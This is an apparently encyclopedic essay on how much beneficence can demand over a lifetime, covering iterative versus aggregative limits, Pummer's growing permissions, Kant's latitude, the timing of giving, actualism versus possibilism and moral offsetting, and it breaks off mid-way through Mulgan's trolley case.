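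The other objection is that intuitions about particular cases are unreliable, as Singer believes. Timmerman replies that this would discredit the intuition about Singer's pond as much as the one about Lisa's. If both intuitions are reliable, the principle is false, and if neither is, the pond case doesn't support it. Singer can still defend the principle as plausible in itself, because Timmerman notes that Singer is less sceptical of intuitions about abstract principles.

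Lisa's case is a good counterexample to a principle that allows no exceptions, but it gives little guidance on where the limit should be. A duty could allow one theatre trip in 80 years and still take nearly everything. Timmerman is inclined to think that Lisa must rescue a great many children, and suggests that affluent people owe to charity whatever they would owe in her position. But her position is worse than a donor's in one way, because she has to spend her days pulling children out of ponds as well as losing the money, and some of the sympathy for her may come from that.

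### Iterative and aggregative approaches

Garrett Cullity's 2004 book *The Moral Demands of Affluence* gave this disagreement its usual terms. Brand-Ballard's review of the book explains that an iterative approach treats each further person in need as though that person were the first, while an aggregative approach limits the duty by the total cost of what the agent has given. Suppose that Lisa has already spent a million dollars saving 5,000 children and could save another for $200. On the iterative approach, only the $200 counts against the next child's life, while on the aggregative approach the million dollars counts too.

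The iterative approach leads to what Cullity calls the Extreme Demand, which Koltonski quotes in full in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*. It requires you to keep giving time and money until there are no more lives to save, or until your share of the cost of saving one more would be a large enough sacrifice by itself to excuse you. We are not about to run out of lives to save, so only the second condition could release you. That condition does set some limit, because giving another $200 is a greater sacrifice the poorer you are. But no single film, book or dinner is worth a life, so you would have to give up nearly all such things before you reached that limit.

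Cullity makes a serious case for the iterative approach before rejecting it. When someone's life is in danger, a beneficent person's reason to help him is that he needs help. What you have done for other people does not reduce his need, so it is hard to see how it could excuse you from helping. Brand-Ballard reports a related argument, that adding up your sacrifices treats the people you could help as one collective recipient, when each is a separate person and the next one has received nothing from you. In *Beneficence*, Forcehimes and Semrau (2019) examine several recent proposals for limiting the duty by what a person has already done or will do, and argue that none succeeds.

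Defenders of the aggregative approach reply that this misdescribes the reason for refusing. A doctor whose neighbours keep asking for a five-minute opinion, for example, may turn some of them away, although no single request is a burden. Her reason is that answering everyone would take over her life, and she can avoid that only by refusing someone. She can give this reason without saying that other people's questions have weakened the claim of the person she refuses.

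This reply shows that a person can accept the duty to save one child from a pond without accepting an unlimited series of such duties, but it leaves open where the limit should be. Refusing to save a life is also much harder to justify than refusing to give a medical opinion.

### Cullity's argument against iteration

Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, argues that the iterative approach undermines the judgements it starts from. His argument has four main steps:

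1. Beneficence can require you to help people get things other than survival. If you could easily pass on information that would reunite someone with a dear friend, it could be wrong not to bother.
2. Someone's interest in having a thing cannot be a good reason for requiring you to help her get it if it would be wrong for her to have it. A cold person would benefit from a warm coat, but that is no reason to require you to give her one that belongs to somebody else.
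3. If the Extreme Demand is correct, it is wrong for people to pursue friendships and personal projects in the way they ordinarily do.
4. Their interests in those things would then create no duty to help them, which contradicts the first step.

Cullity extends the argument to saving lives. He thinks a person's interest in staying alive depends on the friendships, achievements and enjoyments that make the life good. If pursuing those things were wrong, the duty to save the person would lose its basis in beneficence. An argument that starts from the duty to rescue therefore cannot show that nobody is permitted to have a fulfilling life.

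Cullity concludes that we should add the costs up. A person may refuse to give more when the overall cost would be substantial, meaning that other people could have a duty to help her avoid it. Koltonski quotes Cullity's discussion of a "nightmare scenario", in which you meet people in mortal danger everywhere you go. Cullity finds it more plausible that you could save lives in the mornings and have a life of your own in the afternoons. In *Requirement*, Cullity (2004) describes this view as demanding but not puritanical, since it permits some kinds of personal spending and condemns others.

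Brand-Ballard objects to the second step, which Cullity supports with the example of a gangster whose gun has jammed and whom nobody ought to help. The gangster's aim is wrong in itself, but a friendship would be wrong under the Extreme Demand only because the time and money could do more good elsewhere. Brand-Ballard compares the friendship case to dropping a bag of diamonds in a river when you own some of them and stole the rest. Your interest in your own diamonds still gives a passer-by some reason to retrieve the bag, even if the theft is a stronger reason not to.

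Similarly, a drowning man's friendships still give you a reason to save him, even if he should have spent less time on them and more on the poor. Letting him drown would not help the poor. Brand-Ballard thinks the Extreme Demand implies at most that you should save the more altruistic victim when you cannot save both. This seems right, and it means that someone can accept both the duty to rescue and the Extreme Demand. Cullity claims only to have shown that the ordinary judgements he relies on cannot lead to the extreme conclusion, not to have vindicated them.

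Koltonski accepts that people are entitled to live their own lives but denies that this entitlement limits the duty to help. He argues that when social, political and economic institutions are responsible for widespread desperate need, they wrong affluent people as well as those in need, because they leave the affluent with a duty that crowds out everything else. On this view, Lisa would have a legitimate complaint about her situation but would still have to go on rescuing children. Anyone defending a lifetime limit therefore has to show that Lisa may stop, not only that nobody should have to live as she does.

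### Hooker's rule

In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker builds a limit into a general moral theory, rule-consequentialism. He holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalized it. The calculation includes the burdens of getting people to internalize the code.

Driver (2002), in a review of *Ideal Code, Real World*, quotes Hooker's rule about helping people who are needier than oneself, above all the neediest. It requires this help even when the helper's sacrifices add up, over the years, to a significant cost. Hooker adds: "The cost to the agents is to be assessed aggregately, not iteratively." Another version of the rule, later in the book, refers to costs that add up over the course of people's lives.

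Read literally, the rule specifies how much people must be prepared to bear, not when they may stop. The limit comes from Hooker's further claim that instilling a more demanding rule would be too burdensome. He admits that "significant" is vague, but says that the threshold would not require people to give up all their other projects and deep relationships. Driver imagines Molly, who could prevent hundreds of children from going blind by giving her entire fortune to Oxfam. Molly may apparently keep her money, and Driver asks whether this fits the considered view that people should sometimes sacrifice personal projects for a greater good.

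Hooker's limit also depends on how people respond to rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses whether a demanding rule that people obey 30% of the time might do more good than an easier one that they obey 80% of the time. Suppose the demanding rule requires 10 units of help on each occasion and the easier one requires 3. On average, the demanding rule would then produce 3 units of help per occasion and the easier one 2.4. People's reluctance to obey a demanding rule therefore does not by itself show that an easier one is better, though a full comparison would also have to include the burdens of teaching each rule.

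Liam Murphy's "co-operative" view requires you to give only as much as you would have to give if everyone else were doing their part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with a case in which you and someone else could save a third person for $10 each, but the other refuses to pay. Murphy's view would not require you to save the life by paying the full $20 yourself. According to Brand-Ballard, Cullity argues that when some people fail to contribute, those who are still willing should divide the remaining work among themselves. In a world with few willing donors, each donor's fair share would rise until it matched the Extreme Demand.

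### Why a fixed ratio sets no lifetime limit

To make morality less demanding, Samuel Scheffler proposed letting you count your own good for more than other people's, perhaps up to ten times as much. You would then have to help only when others would gain more than ten times what you would lose. This excuses you from giving up your life to save two strangers, so it may also seem to keep the total sacrifice required over a lifetime within reason.

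The Stanford Encyclopedia shows why it does not. If an act costs you 1 unit and brings others 10, the ratio is ten to one. A hundred such acts cost you 100 units and bring others 1,000, which is still ten to one. More generally, if act i costs you cᵢ and brings others bᵢ, and each bᵢ is more than r times cᵢ, then

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > r × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

If the ratio requires you to perform each act, the same ratio applied to the whole series requires you to perform them all, however large the total sacrifice. Raising the ratio exempts you from some acts but doesn't limit the total sacrifice required by the others. Cullity makes the same point about any extra weight a person gives her own interests. If she still has a duty to save a life when the sacrifice is trivial, and there are enough lives to save, the total sacrifice will be extreme.

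A threshold for the good done does not limit sacrifice either. In the earlier example of the ten occasions, the standard was 60 units of good in total, but reaching 60 might take one person a few evenings and require another to give up everything she has. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar objection to satisficing in general. Suppose you could save six people by giving up your life. A duty to achieve two thirds of the best possible improvement would not require you to save all six, but could require you to die saving four. To protect people from excessive sacrifice, a standard has to take account of what they give up.

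### A cap on lifetime sacrifice

The simplest way to limit what a lifetime of helping can require is to cap the total sacrifice. Once your sacrifices reach the cap, you don't have to make any more. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to satisficing, since you have to give up only a reasonable amount of your own good. It also points out the drawback that, once you have reached the cap, you don't have to spend even $1 to save a drowning child.

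Suppose the lifetime cap is 50 units and a generous woman reaches it at 40. For the rest of her life, she could walk past a child drowning in Singer's pond to keep her shoes dry. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, notes that Hooker accepts that someone who has done enough may refuse further sacrifices, even though this can seem mean. Hooker leaves room for an exception when extreme self-sacrifice is the only way to achieve something like saving a significant proportion of humanity, but that exception would not cover saving one child.

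Woollard takes up Robert Noggle's objection that limits of this kind have highly counterintuitive implications. She argues that distinguishing between types of case in which we could save a life can keep morality from demanding too much without a counterintuitive limit on aid. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case that supports such a distinction. You are on your way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives when you see a child drowning. Many people think you should stop for the child, although the donation would save more people. If they are right, emergency rescue may be a separate and stronger duty than general beneficence, and a cap on charitable giving could apply without limiting the duty to rescue.

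Woollard recognizes that the distinction between charity and rescue must not be arbitrary. It would also have to handle Lisa's case, in which every pond she passes is an emergency. If the cap covered only charity, and the duty of rescue had no limit of its own, she would have to keep rescuing people and would never get to the theatre.

Counting only sacrifice creates another difficulty, because someone who helps inefficiently can reach the cap after doing very little good. With a cap of 50 units of sacrifice, a person whose every unit brings others 15 units of good will produce 750 units by the time she reaches it, while a person whose every unit brings only 2 will produce 100. A person should not be able to reach the cap through needless sacrifice, so it makes sense to count a sacrifice only up to what an effective way of giving the same help would have required.

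### Pummer's alternative

Theron Pummer discusses frequent rescues in chapter 6 of *The Rules of Rescue* (2023). He proposes that lifetime costs strengthen your permission to refuse, rather than setting a cap on what you must do. According to Muñoz's review of the book, Pummer holds that your reasons to save someone are just as strong when you have already saved many others. He can therefore answer Cullity's case for iteration by saying that the thousand-and-first person's need counts in full, but your permission to avoid further costs has grown and may now outweigh it.

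The Stanford Encyclopedia explains Pummer's proposal as an extension of a view about single sacrifices. On that view, the extra weight you may give your own good increases with the size of your loss. For example, you might be free to avoid a headache only if the benefit to others is less than five times as great as your loss, but free to keep your legs even if the benefit is twenty times as great. Pummer applies the same idea to what you lose over your whole life.

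Some made-up numbers show how this works. Let C be the total that a woman has already given up in helping others, and suppose that she must help only when the benefit is more than R times the cost, where

R = 10 + C/10.

Each rescue leaves her 1 unit worse off and the other person 15 units better off. At first R is 10, so she has to help. After 30 rescues R has risen to 13, and she still has to help. After 50 rescues R reaches 15, and she no longer has to help, because the next rescue would not bring more than 15 units of benefit.

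So far this looks the same as a cap of 50, but the two differ when she gets a chance to do more good without giving up more.

| Benefit for each unit of cost | Total past cost at which the duty lapses |
|---|---|
| 12 | 20 |
| 15 | 50 |
| 20 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9,900 |

After her fiftieth rescue, she may refuse another at 15 to 1 but not at 20 to 1, and she certainly has to spend $1 to save a child. The formula therefore avoids the cap's worst implication.

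However, it may not give Lisa much relief. Suppose that a child's life is worth 10,000 times as much as $200 is worth to her, and ignore the fact that each loss will hurt more as she gets poorer. If each $200 counts as one unit, her duty would lapse only after 99,900 rescues, which would cost almost $20 million. One rescue a day for 80 years would be only about 29,000. To release her after 1,000 rescues, R would have to rise by about 10 for each unit of past cost, a hundred times as fast as in the formula. Whether ordinary people ever benefit from the permission therefore depends on how quickly past costs strengthen it.

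A lifetime limit also depends on which costs count toward it. Muñoz reports that Pummer counts even the inconvenience of being constantly alert to chances to help. Pummer also distinguishes between commitments people responsibly take on and family ties they did not choose, so spending on a pickleball club cannot justify giving less to charity, but paying a parent's medical bills can. The costs can include future sacrifices as well as past ones, though whether someone may refuse to help now because she expects to give later depends partly on timing.

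Muñoz has a more basic doubt about Pummer's permissions, though he does not direct it at the chapter on frequent rescues. He would base them on people's rights over their bodies and property instead of on costs. In his example, two swimmers fleeing a shark find a canoe that belongs to nobody and holds only one. Whoever is left behind will lose a leg. Pummer's view implies that one swimmer may take the canoe, even if the other needs it more, because doing so spares him a cost. A permission based on ownership would not extend to the canoe. If Muñoz is right, defenders of a lifetime limit need a new explanation of why the permission should grow, since Lisa owns her last $200 in the same way as she owned her first.

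Pummer's permission lets people stop helping but never forbids them to continue. Portmore's account of rationality is more restrictive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. He assesses courses of conduct, up to a whole life, and requires a "reasonable balance" between altruism and self-interest. This lets people choose freely on most occasions, since someone who relaxes today could volunteer tomorrow. But it also makes a saint's life of continuous giving irrational as a whole, even though almost every gift in it is rational. Many people would reject that verdict, and a theory can limit what morality requires without limiting how much a person may give.

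### Past selfishness

If past generosity strengthens the permission to refuse, past selfishness might weaken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia considers someone who has had many chances to give others benefits far more than ten times as great as her own sacrifice, and has wrongly refused them all. She can now give someone a benefit nine times as great as what she would give up. Her record may require her to help, even though another person could decline. The entry suggests that people who spend their careers working mostly for themselves and then "give back" in retirement may be responding to a similar weakening of their permission to refuse.

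The formula above is already less favourable to her than to a generous person. Her past sacrifices are zero, so her R stays at 10, while R is 15 for someone who has given up 50 units. One reason to lower hers below 10 is that she would otherwise keep the whole benefit of her earlier refusals and owe no more than a young person who has never had the chance to help anyone. But the people she could help now are usually not the ones she refused, so it is not clear why they should have a stronger claim on her than on anybody else. Someone who accepts Cullity's case for iteration will say that neither past generosity nor past selfishness towards others affects what she owes the next person.

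If selfishness does count, it should be measured by wrongful refusals to help, not simply by how little someone has given. A person who was poor or ill for most of her life may have sacrificed nothing for others because she had nothing to spare. Making up for refusals to help is also different from making up for harm, because doing good elsewhere may not make up for harm.

The adjustment needs a lower limit too. Suppose R falls by 0.1 for every unit someone has wrongly kept for herself. After 20 units, R is 8, so she must help when the benefit is nine times the cost. After 81 units, R is 1.9, so she must give up her life to save two people. The Stanford Encyclopedia holds that no amount of past selfishness should have that result. A minimum for R would prevent it, as would a rule that past selfishness can increase only the smaller sacrifices a person has to make.

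For generous people, R needs an upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that however much you have sacrificed, you should still save a life if the sacrifice is as small as dirtying your clothes. But an upper limit brings back the problem of repetition. If R can never exceed 1,000 and each of Lisa's rescues offers 10,000 to 1, her duty to rescue will never end. The exception for tiny sacrifices is reasonable only if such rescues are rare or demand so little that a lifetime of them would be bearable. Saving someone for $1 every day for 80 years would cost about $29,000. At $200 a day, it would cost more than $5.8 million.

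## Deciding when to do one's share, and allowing for one's own later failures

A lifetime standard fixes how much a person must do and lets her decide when. Someone who owes a tenth of what she earns over a career could meet the standard by giving it all while she is young, spreading it over forty years or leaving it until the end. If she puts it off, she relies on her later self to give the money, and she may have good evidence that she won't.

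### Kant's latitude

The best-known account of this freedom is in the introduction to the second part of Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), which T. K. Abbott translated as *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*. Kant holds that ethics lays down laws for maxims, the general policies on which people act, not for the actions themselves. Everyone must adopt the happiness of others as an end, but the law "cannot definitely assign how and how much we should do" towards it. He gives only a rough upper limit. A policy of sacrificing one's own happiness and "true wants" to other people's would contradict itself if everyone adopted it, and each person must judge her own true wants.

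Kant also gives a scoring scheme for imperfect duties. Fulfilling one earns merit, which he writes as +a. Failing to fulfil one usually scores 0, and scores −a only if the agent has made it her principle not to help. So letting an opportunity pass normally leaves her record unchanged.

Interpreters disagree about another remark in the same discussion, where Kant writes that latitude does not permit exceptions to the maxim. It only allows people to limit one maxim of duty by another, as when love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbours in general.

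On the strict reading, a person may pass up a chance to help only when another duty conflicts with helping. Galvin (2025), in *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, describes the versions that Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld defend. In Kleingeld's example, a student may stop helping others while she prepares for exams, because she also has a duty to develop her talents, but she should stop studying to help an injured hiker. In Timmermann's example, a donor may choose between Oxfam and the German charity Brot für die Welt but must donate the money. Hope (2022), in *Perfect and Imperfect Duty*, expresses the strict view by saying that nobody can say "I've done enough for now" and cite only the duty itself as the reason. Hope assumes this view without defending it and notes that it contradicts Thomas Hill's work.

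Hill is the leading defender of the lenient reading, on which people may sometimes decline to help just because they would rather do something else. Marcia Baron argues that the latitude Kant allows makes a separate category of supererogatory acts unnecessary. *An Unapologetic Defense of Kant's Ethics* (Stark 1998) reports her view that people need not do everything in their power for others but may not refuse to help altogether.

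Galvin sides with the lenient reading. He takes the remark about parents as an example of how latitude works, not as a complete list of permissible excuses. He also points out that when a weightier duty conflicts with helping, the agent *must* follow the weightier duty, so not helping is required rather than permitted. The strict reading then leaves her a choice only about means. Galvin's best argument is that perfect duties allow that choice too, since someone who owes $5 can pay in cash or by cheque, whereas Kant says that imperfect duties also leave open how much to do. Galvin adds that affluent people can nearly always help somebody, so a strict duty would apply to them at every waking moment, but a defender of the strict reading could accept that and conclude that Kant's ethics is demanding.

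On the strict reading, a person must help now unless another duty prevents it, which leaves almost nothing to decide about timing. A lifetime standard that lets people choose when to help needs something like the lenient reading, and it goes beyond Kant once it sets a figure. Even the lenient reading has limits. Galvin remarks that if Elon Musk wrote Oxfam a cheque for $5, it would hardly count as acting beneficently.

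In *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties*, Portmore (2023) argues that people fulfil an imperfect duty by forming at least the attitudes that having the relevant end involves, and exceed it by forming better ones. A woman of 25 who decides not to think about other people's needs until she is 65 could still do her full share on time. But on Portmore's account she is already failing in her duty, because she would not have other people's happiness as an end during those forty years. Another woman who saves carefully in order to give at 65 may be fulfilling her duty before she has given anything.

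Latitude also makes it harder to say when someone has exceeded a duty. In an earlier paper, *Transitivity, Moral Latitude, and Supererogation*, Portmore (2015) describes what he takes to be the standard account, on which an act is supererogatory if it is optional and the agent has more moral reason to do it than to do some permissible alternative. Suppose a woman owes $200,000 over her life and has given nothing so far. If she may give nothing today, giving $1 is supererogatory on that account, although she has barely started on what she owes. Portmore calls this kind of difficulty "the latitude problem".

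### Giving early, evenly or late

In a 2022 essay for Oxford University Press, *When can you refuse to rescue?*, Theron Pummer supposes that you must use at least about 10% of your lifetime money and time to help distant strangers, and asks when you must do it. He presumes that you don't have to spend the first several years of adulthood saving them, with breaks only for food and sleep, until you reach 10%. He finds it more promising to say that you may decline on any given occasion as long as you can still reach 10% later.

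Suppose a woman will earn $50,000 a year for 40 years, needs $25,000 a year to live on, and saves nothing. She will earn $2 million, so her share, a tenth of that, is $200,000. She can give nothing for 32 years and still reach it by giving $25,000 in each of the last eight. In those eight years she has no choice about when to give, just as Scrooge has none when he comes to the last of his ten known chances.

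Her plan may fail before then. If she has an independent chance p each year of permanently losing the opportunity, the chance that she still has it after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, that chance is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after ten years, about 36% after twenty, and about 21% after thirty. The last column below shows the same risk applied to three ways of giving the $200,000, with the first year treated as certain.

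| Plan | Payments | Given after 20 years | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $25,000 a year in years 1–8 | $200,000 | about $168,000 |
| Even | $5,000 a year in years 1–40 | $100,000 | about $87,000 |
| Late | $25,000 a year in years 33–40 | $0 | about $33,000 |

Early giving does best on these figures, but it takes everything she can spare throughout her twenties. Giving evenly has an advantage the expected totals don't show, because she meets the standard however long her career lasts. If it ends after 20 years, for example, she will have earned $1 million and given exactly the $100,000 she owes. The late giver meets the standard only if her career lasts until year 40.

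Delay can still be worthwhile. A gift with a 60% chance of happening must do about 1.67 times as much good to match a certain gift today. A donor who can invest her money would therefore need a return of about 5.3% a year to break even, unless she expects to find a better use for it later. The 5% annual risk is also an invented figure, and a careful donor should ask what her own risk consists of. Although she can do little about the chance of dying young, she can greatly reduce the chance of changing her mind, for instance by putting the money where she can't get it back.

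Pummer would let you refuse to make a sacrifice now if you reasonably expect that, over your life, you will have sacrificed enough to help others. A young doctor with a standing order and a record of keeping to her plans can meet this test before she has given much, but someone who has broken the same resolution every January for ten years can't. Pummer does not think the mere possibility of giving later is always enough. He writes that if you are quite unsure that you will help enough later, a morally decent person would help now.

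If the late giver fails, it is hard to say when she did wrong. By year 40 she has spent the money, and if "ought" implies "can", it is no longer true that she ought to give $200,000. Goldman (1976), in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, discusses a smaller case with the same difficulty. A teacher promises her students a list of paper topics on Wednesday, puts off writing it, and arrives without one. She can't produce the list in class, but surely that doesn't excuse her. Goldman's solution is to give each obligation two dates, one for when it holds and one for the act. As of Tuesday night, the teacher ought to hand out the list on Wednesday. As of Wednesday, she no longer has that obligation, but she did wrong by breaking the earlier one. Likewise, the late giver did wrong in the years when she could still have reached her total but let the chance pass.

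Pummer imagines someone who is a saint in her twenties, giving more than morality could require of a whole life, and then spends the rest of her life sipping margaritas. A standard based on lifetime totals would permit this, though Pummer says this verdict may seem implausible.

### A duty that grows

The retired saint is a problem for any standard based only on the total. In *Altruism and Ambition in the Dynamic Moral Life*, Dougherty proposes a dynamic view of beneficence, which concerns the pattern a person's altruism must take over time. Observers think impressive altruists already do more than enough, while the altruists feel they must do more. Dougherty starts from this disagreement and argues that both can be right. The demands of beneficence may be moderate, but people also have a duty to develop themselves morally, and the two duties together can increase the sacrifice a person owes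 without making it immoderate.

Suppose the woman on $50,000 a year gives 4% of her income in her first decade of work, 8% in the second, 12% in the third and 16% in the fourth, for a total of $200,000. If she reverses the order, she gives the same amount, but her altruism shrinks as she gets older. The two careers are equal by lifetime total, but the first can be better on a dynamic view. That view can also explain what is wrong with the margaritas without denying that the saint has given a great deal.

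The rising schedule is more exposed to the risk that she stops giving. After 20 years she has given $60,000, $40,000 less than if she had given evenly, and the people who needed help in those years gain nothing from her later improvement. The schedule could also reward a low start, because a person who begins by giving almost nothing has plenty of room to improve. A minimum for each decade would prevent that. Anyone who adopts a rising schedule would do well to commit to the later increases in advance, since the largest gifts come in the years she knows least about.

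### Professor Procrastinate

So far, a person's likely failures have counted as a risk, much like illness. But people change their own minds, and philosophers disagree about whether they may plan around their own future wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains the dispute with Goldman's 1978 case. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that the student will soon present when applying for jobs. If she accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she accepts and doesn't write it, the student will get no job. She could write the review, but if she accepts, she will freely put it off and never do it.

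Suppose that accepting and writing is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing is worth 0. *Possibilism* is the view that a person ought to do an act if and only if it belongs to the best series of acts open to her over the rest of her life. The best series here is to accept and write, so Procrastinate ought to accept. *Actualism* is the view that what a person ought to do depends on what would actually happen after each act. Accepting would lead to 0 and declining to 6, so she ought to decline. Possibilists and actualists can agree about what she is able to do, but they disagree about whether a course that she could follow, but wouldn't, is relevant to what she should do now.

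The main objection to possibilism is that obeying it can lead to the worst result. Procrastinate does her duty by accepting, but she never writes the review and the student ends up with nothing. The objection gets stronger as the stakes rise, because possibilism still tells her to accept however terrible the result of not writing would be. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and perhaps also a conditional one to decline if she is not going to write. That seems a fair description of her situation, but it gives her two answers about what to tell the student.

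A friend who knew her well would advise her to decline, which also looks like evidence for actualism. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, denies that good advice has to be true. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

Christopher Woodard argues from a prudential case instead, in which Smith is afraid of flying and would not board the plane if he bought a ticket. Buying a ticket and flying would be best for Smith, but Woodard finds it hard to believe that Smith's fear has no bearing on whether he should buy one. Michael Zimmerman replies that possibilism treats the prudential and moral cases alike, because both depend on what the agent can control. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but buying the ticket still looks like a waste of money.

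The usual complaint against actualism is that it lets people off too easily. Under actualism, Procrastinate has no duty to help because she is unreliable, while a conscientious colleague in her place would have that duty. Goldman nevertheless argued in a 1976 paper that people should heed their moral limitations. The paper opens with a line from Iris Murdoch's novel *The Bell*, in which a character recommends the lower act one can manage over the higher act one bungles.

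Simple actualism also has a logical defect. It applies to sequences of acts as well as single acts, and the sequence of accepting and writing would produce 10, which is better than declining. It therefore implies that Procrastinate ought to accept and write and also that she ought to decline, though she can't do both. Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel each developed a version of actualism that avoids this result.

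### The same case with a threshold of 6

All these verdicts assume that Procrastinate must do the best she can. If a result of 6 is good enough, possibilism no longer requires her to accept. It permits her to accept, because accepting can lead to 10, or to decline, because declining leads to 6. Actualism permits her only to decline.

| View | Accept | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Actualism | wrong (0) | permissible (6) |
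| Possibilism | permissible (up to 10) | permissible (6) |
| Securitism, if she can now ensure that she will write | permissible (10) | permissible (6) |
| Securitism, if she can't | wrong (0) | permissible (6) |

The threshold weakens the worst-outcome objection, because possibilism now merely permits the act that leads to 0. Raising the threshold to 7 brings the conflict back. Declining is then not good enough for a possibilist, so she must accept. For an actualist, neither act reaches 7, so she chooses the better one and declines.

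Portmore's *securitism*, the position in the last two rows, lies between the other two views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links it to a narrow sense of ability, on which a person can now do something later only if she would do it given that she now wanted to. The options that matter are therefore those she can secure now. If Procrastinate would write the review after making a firm resolution today, or after arranging for the student to collect it on Friday, then accepting and writing is one of her options, and she can't use her laziness as an excuse for ignoring it. If nothing she could intend today would lead her to write the review, accepting and writing isn't an option. Securitism seems the most useful of the three views for someone making a decision, because on this view she should look for a way to bind herself before concluding that she is too unreliable to help.

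Actualism excuses the unreliable professor from a demanding commitment, but it can be stricter than possibilism about lifetime giving. Suppose that a woman of 25 can either sign a standing order for a tenth of her income, which she would never cancel, or wait. If she waits, she could give her full share later but will give nothing. If the threshold is a tenth, a possibilist lets her wait, because she could still give enough over her life. An actualist requires her to sign now. A securitist does too, unless a resolution she can form today would make her give later. Pummer's test also requires her to sign if she can foresee her failure, because it depends on what she can reasonably expect herself to give.

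### Judging whole life histories

Feldman states possibilism in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things could go. A world is accessible to a person at a time if she can still bring it about by what she does for the rest of her life. She ought to bring about a state of affairs if it occurs in some accessible world and in every accessible world at least as good as that one. In effect, she ought to do what she does in the best world still open to her. This avoids the logical defect of simple actualism, because when one world is best, all her obligations come from that world and she can fulfil them together.

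A good-enough standard weakens this guarantee. If the standard is "at least 6" instead of "best", Procrastinate has two acceptable histories, one in which she accepts and writes and one in which she declines and doesn't write. Accepting is part of the first and not writing is part of the second, so each is permissible when judged alone, but doing both produces 0. The judge therefore has to check whether a single good-enough history contains everything Procrastinate does, and check again after each choice. Once she has accepted, she has to write for her history to be good enough.

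Asking again after each choice solves that problem when the threshold is a fixed number, but creates another when the threshold is a fraction of the best result still available.

### Keeping 60% at each of three forks

Suppose an agent faces three choices in a row, and the best result she can reach at the start is worth 100. The standard is comparative and requires each choice to keep at least 60% of the best result still reachable. If she does the minimum each time, the best she can reach is 60 after the first choice and 36 after the second, and she is left with 21.6 after the third.

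| Fork | Best reachable before | The bar (60% of that) | Best reachable after | Actual final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 21.6 |
| 2 | 60 | 36 | 36 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 36 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 21.6 |

If the judge values each choice by its best continuation, as a possibilist does, all three pass, although the agent ends up with little more than a fifth of what she could have had. If the judge uses the actual continuation instead, only the third passes. The first two are each worth 21.6, which is below their bars of 60 and 36.

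But this second method works only because the bar still depends on what the agent *could* achieve. A thorough actualist would also judge the alternatives by what the agent would actually do after them. Suppose that she would take the 60% option at the later forks whatever she did at the first. The best first choice would then lead to 36 in the end, not 100, so her expected laziness lowers the bar to 60% of 36, or 21.6. Her actual choice leads to 21.6, so it passes, and by the same calculation she also passes at the other two forks.

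The best result still reachable is a poor benchmark for a similar reason: each choice that falls short of it lowers the bar for the next. A maximizer avoids this problem because she takes the best option every time, so the best reachable result stays at 100. Goldman points out that an agent can lose options along the way, so the alternatives to a future act depend on the time from which one counts them. At the third fork, the agent's best alternative is worth 36 counting from that moment, but 100 counting from the start.

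The simplest repair is to set the bar at 60 before the first choice and keep it there. The agent may drop from 100 to 60 at the first fork, but that uses up all her slack, so she must take the best option at the next two. If she would rather save some slack for later, she can keep a larger fraction at each fork. With n forks and an overall target of 60%, that fraction is the nth root of 0.6. For three forks it is about 84%, which takes her from 100 to 84, 71 and 60. For ten forks it is about 95%. Keeping only 60% at each of the ten would leave her with 0.6 out of 100. She has to know roughly how many forks are coming, and if she underestimates, she will end up below the target.

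## What good conduct cannot offset

A lifetime total lets an agent make up for a bad year with a good one. In the examples so far, she has only had to make up for helping too little. But people also break promises and injure one another, and if the total just adds the good and subtracts the bad, an injury counts as just another shortfall in helping.

In *Moral Offsetting*, Foerster distinguishes two things an agent might hope to achieve by doing extra good. A good act offsets the *wrongness* of a bad one if the bad act would be wrong by itself but doing both is permissible. It offsets the bad act's *blameworthiness* if doing both leaves the agent no worse a person than doing neither. Someone who offsets only the blameworthiness has still acted wrongly, although her record as a whole is no worse.

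Surplus good can make a failure to help permissible. Foerster imagines someone who must help either Gail or Ben, but not both. Not helping Ben is wrong if she helps nobody, but permissible if she helps Gail. Broome (2012), in *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, calls the duty to make the world better a duty of goodness, and most people think no particular person has a right to its performance. If so, Ben cannot complain that the help went to Gail.

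Broome contrasts this with duties of justice, which an agent owes to particular people. Keeping a promise is one example. In Amanda Askell's *Can we offset immorality?* (2016), someone promises to make it to a game, works late and misses it, and takes the other person out to dinner instead. The dinner makes things better, which dinner for a stranger wouldn't, but it makes missing the game permissible only if the other person agrees to the exchange.

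Harm is the most disputed case. Foerster gives the example of Jeff, who calculates that eating meat for a year does as much harm to animals as a $200 donation to animal welfare charities would prevent. He would rather donate and eat meat than do neither, so he does both, though his donation helps different animals from the ones he harms.

### The objection that satisficing permits gratuitous harm

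Tim Mulgan argued in 2001 that satisficers "get away with murder". Turri, in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, retells his main case. A trolley with ten people aboard is heading for a cliff, and Mary is on a bridge with two sandbags and a bystander called Bob. She has four ways to stop it, none of which costs her anything:

| Mary's option | Who dies |
|---|---|
| Throw the heavy sandbag | nobody |
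| Throw the light sandbag | two passengers |
| Throw Bob | Bob and one passenger |
| Shoot Bob, so that his body stops the trolley | Bob |

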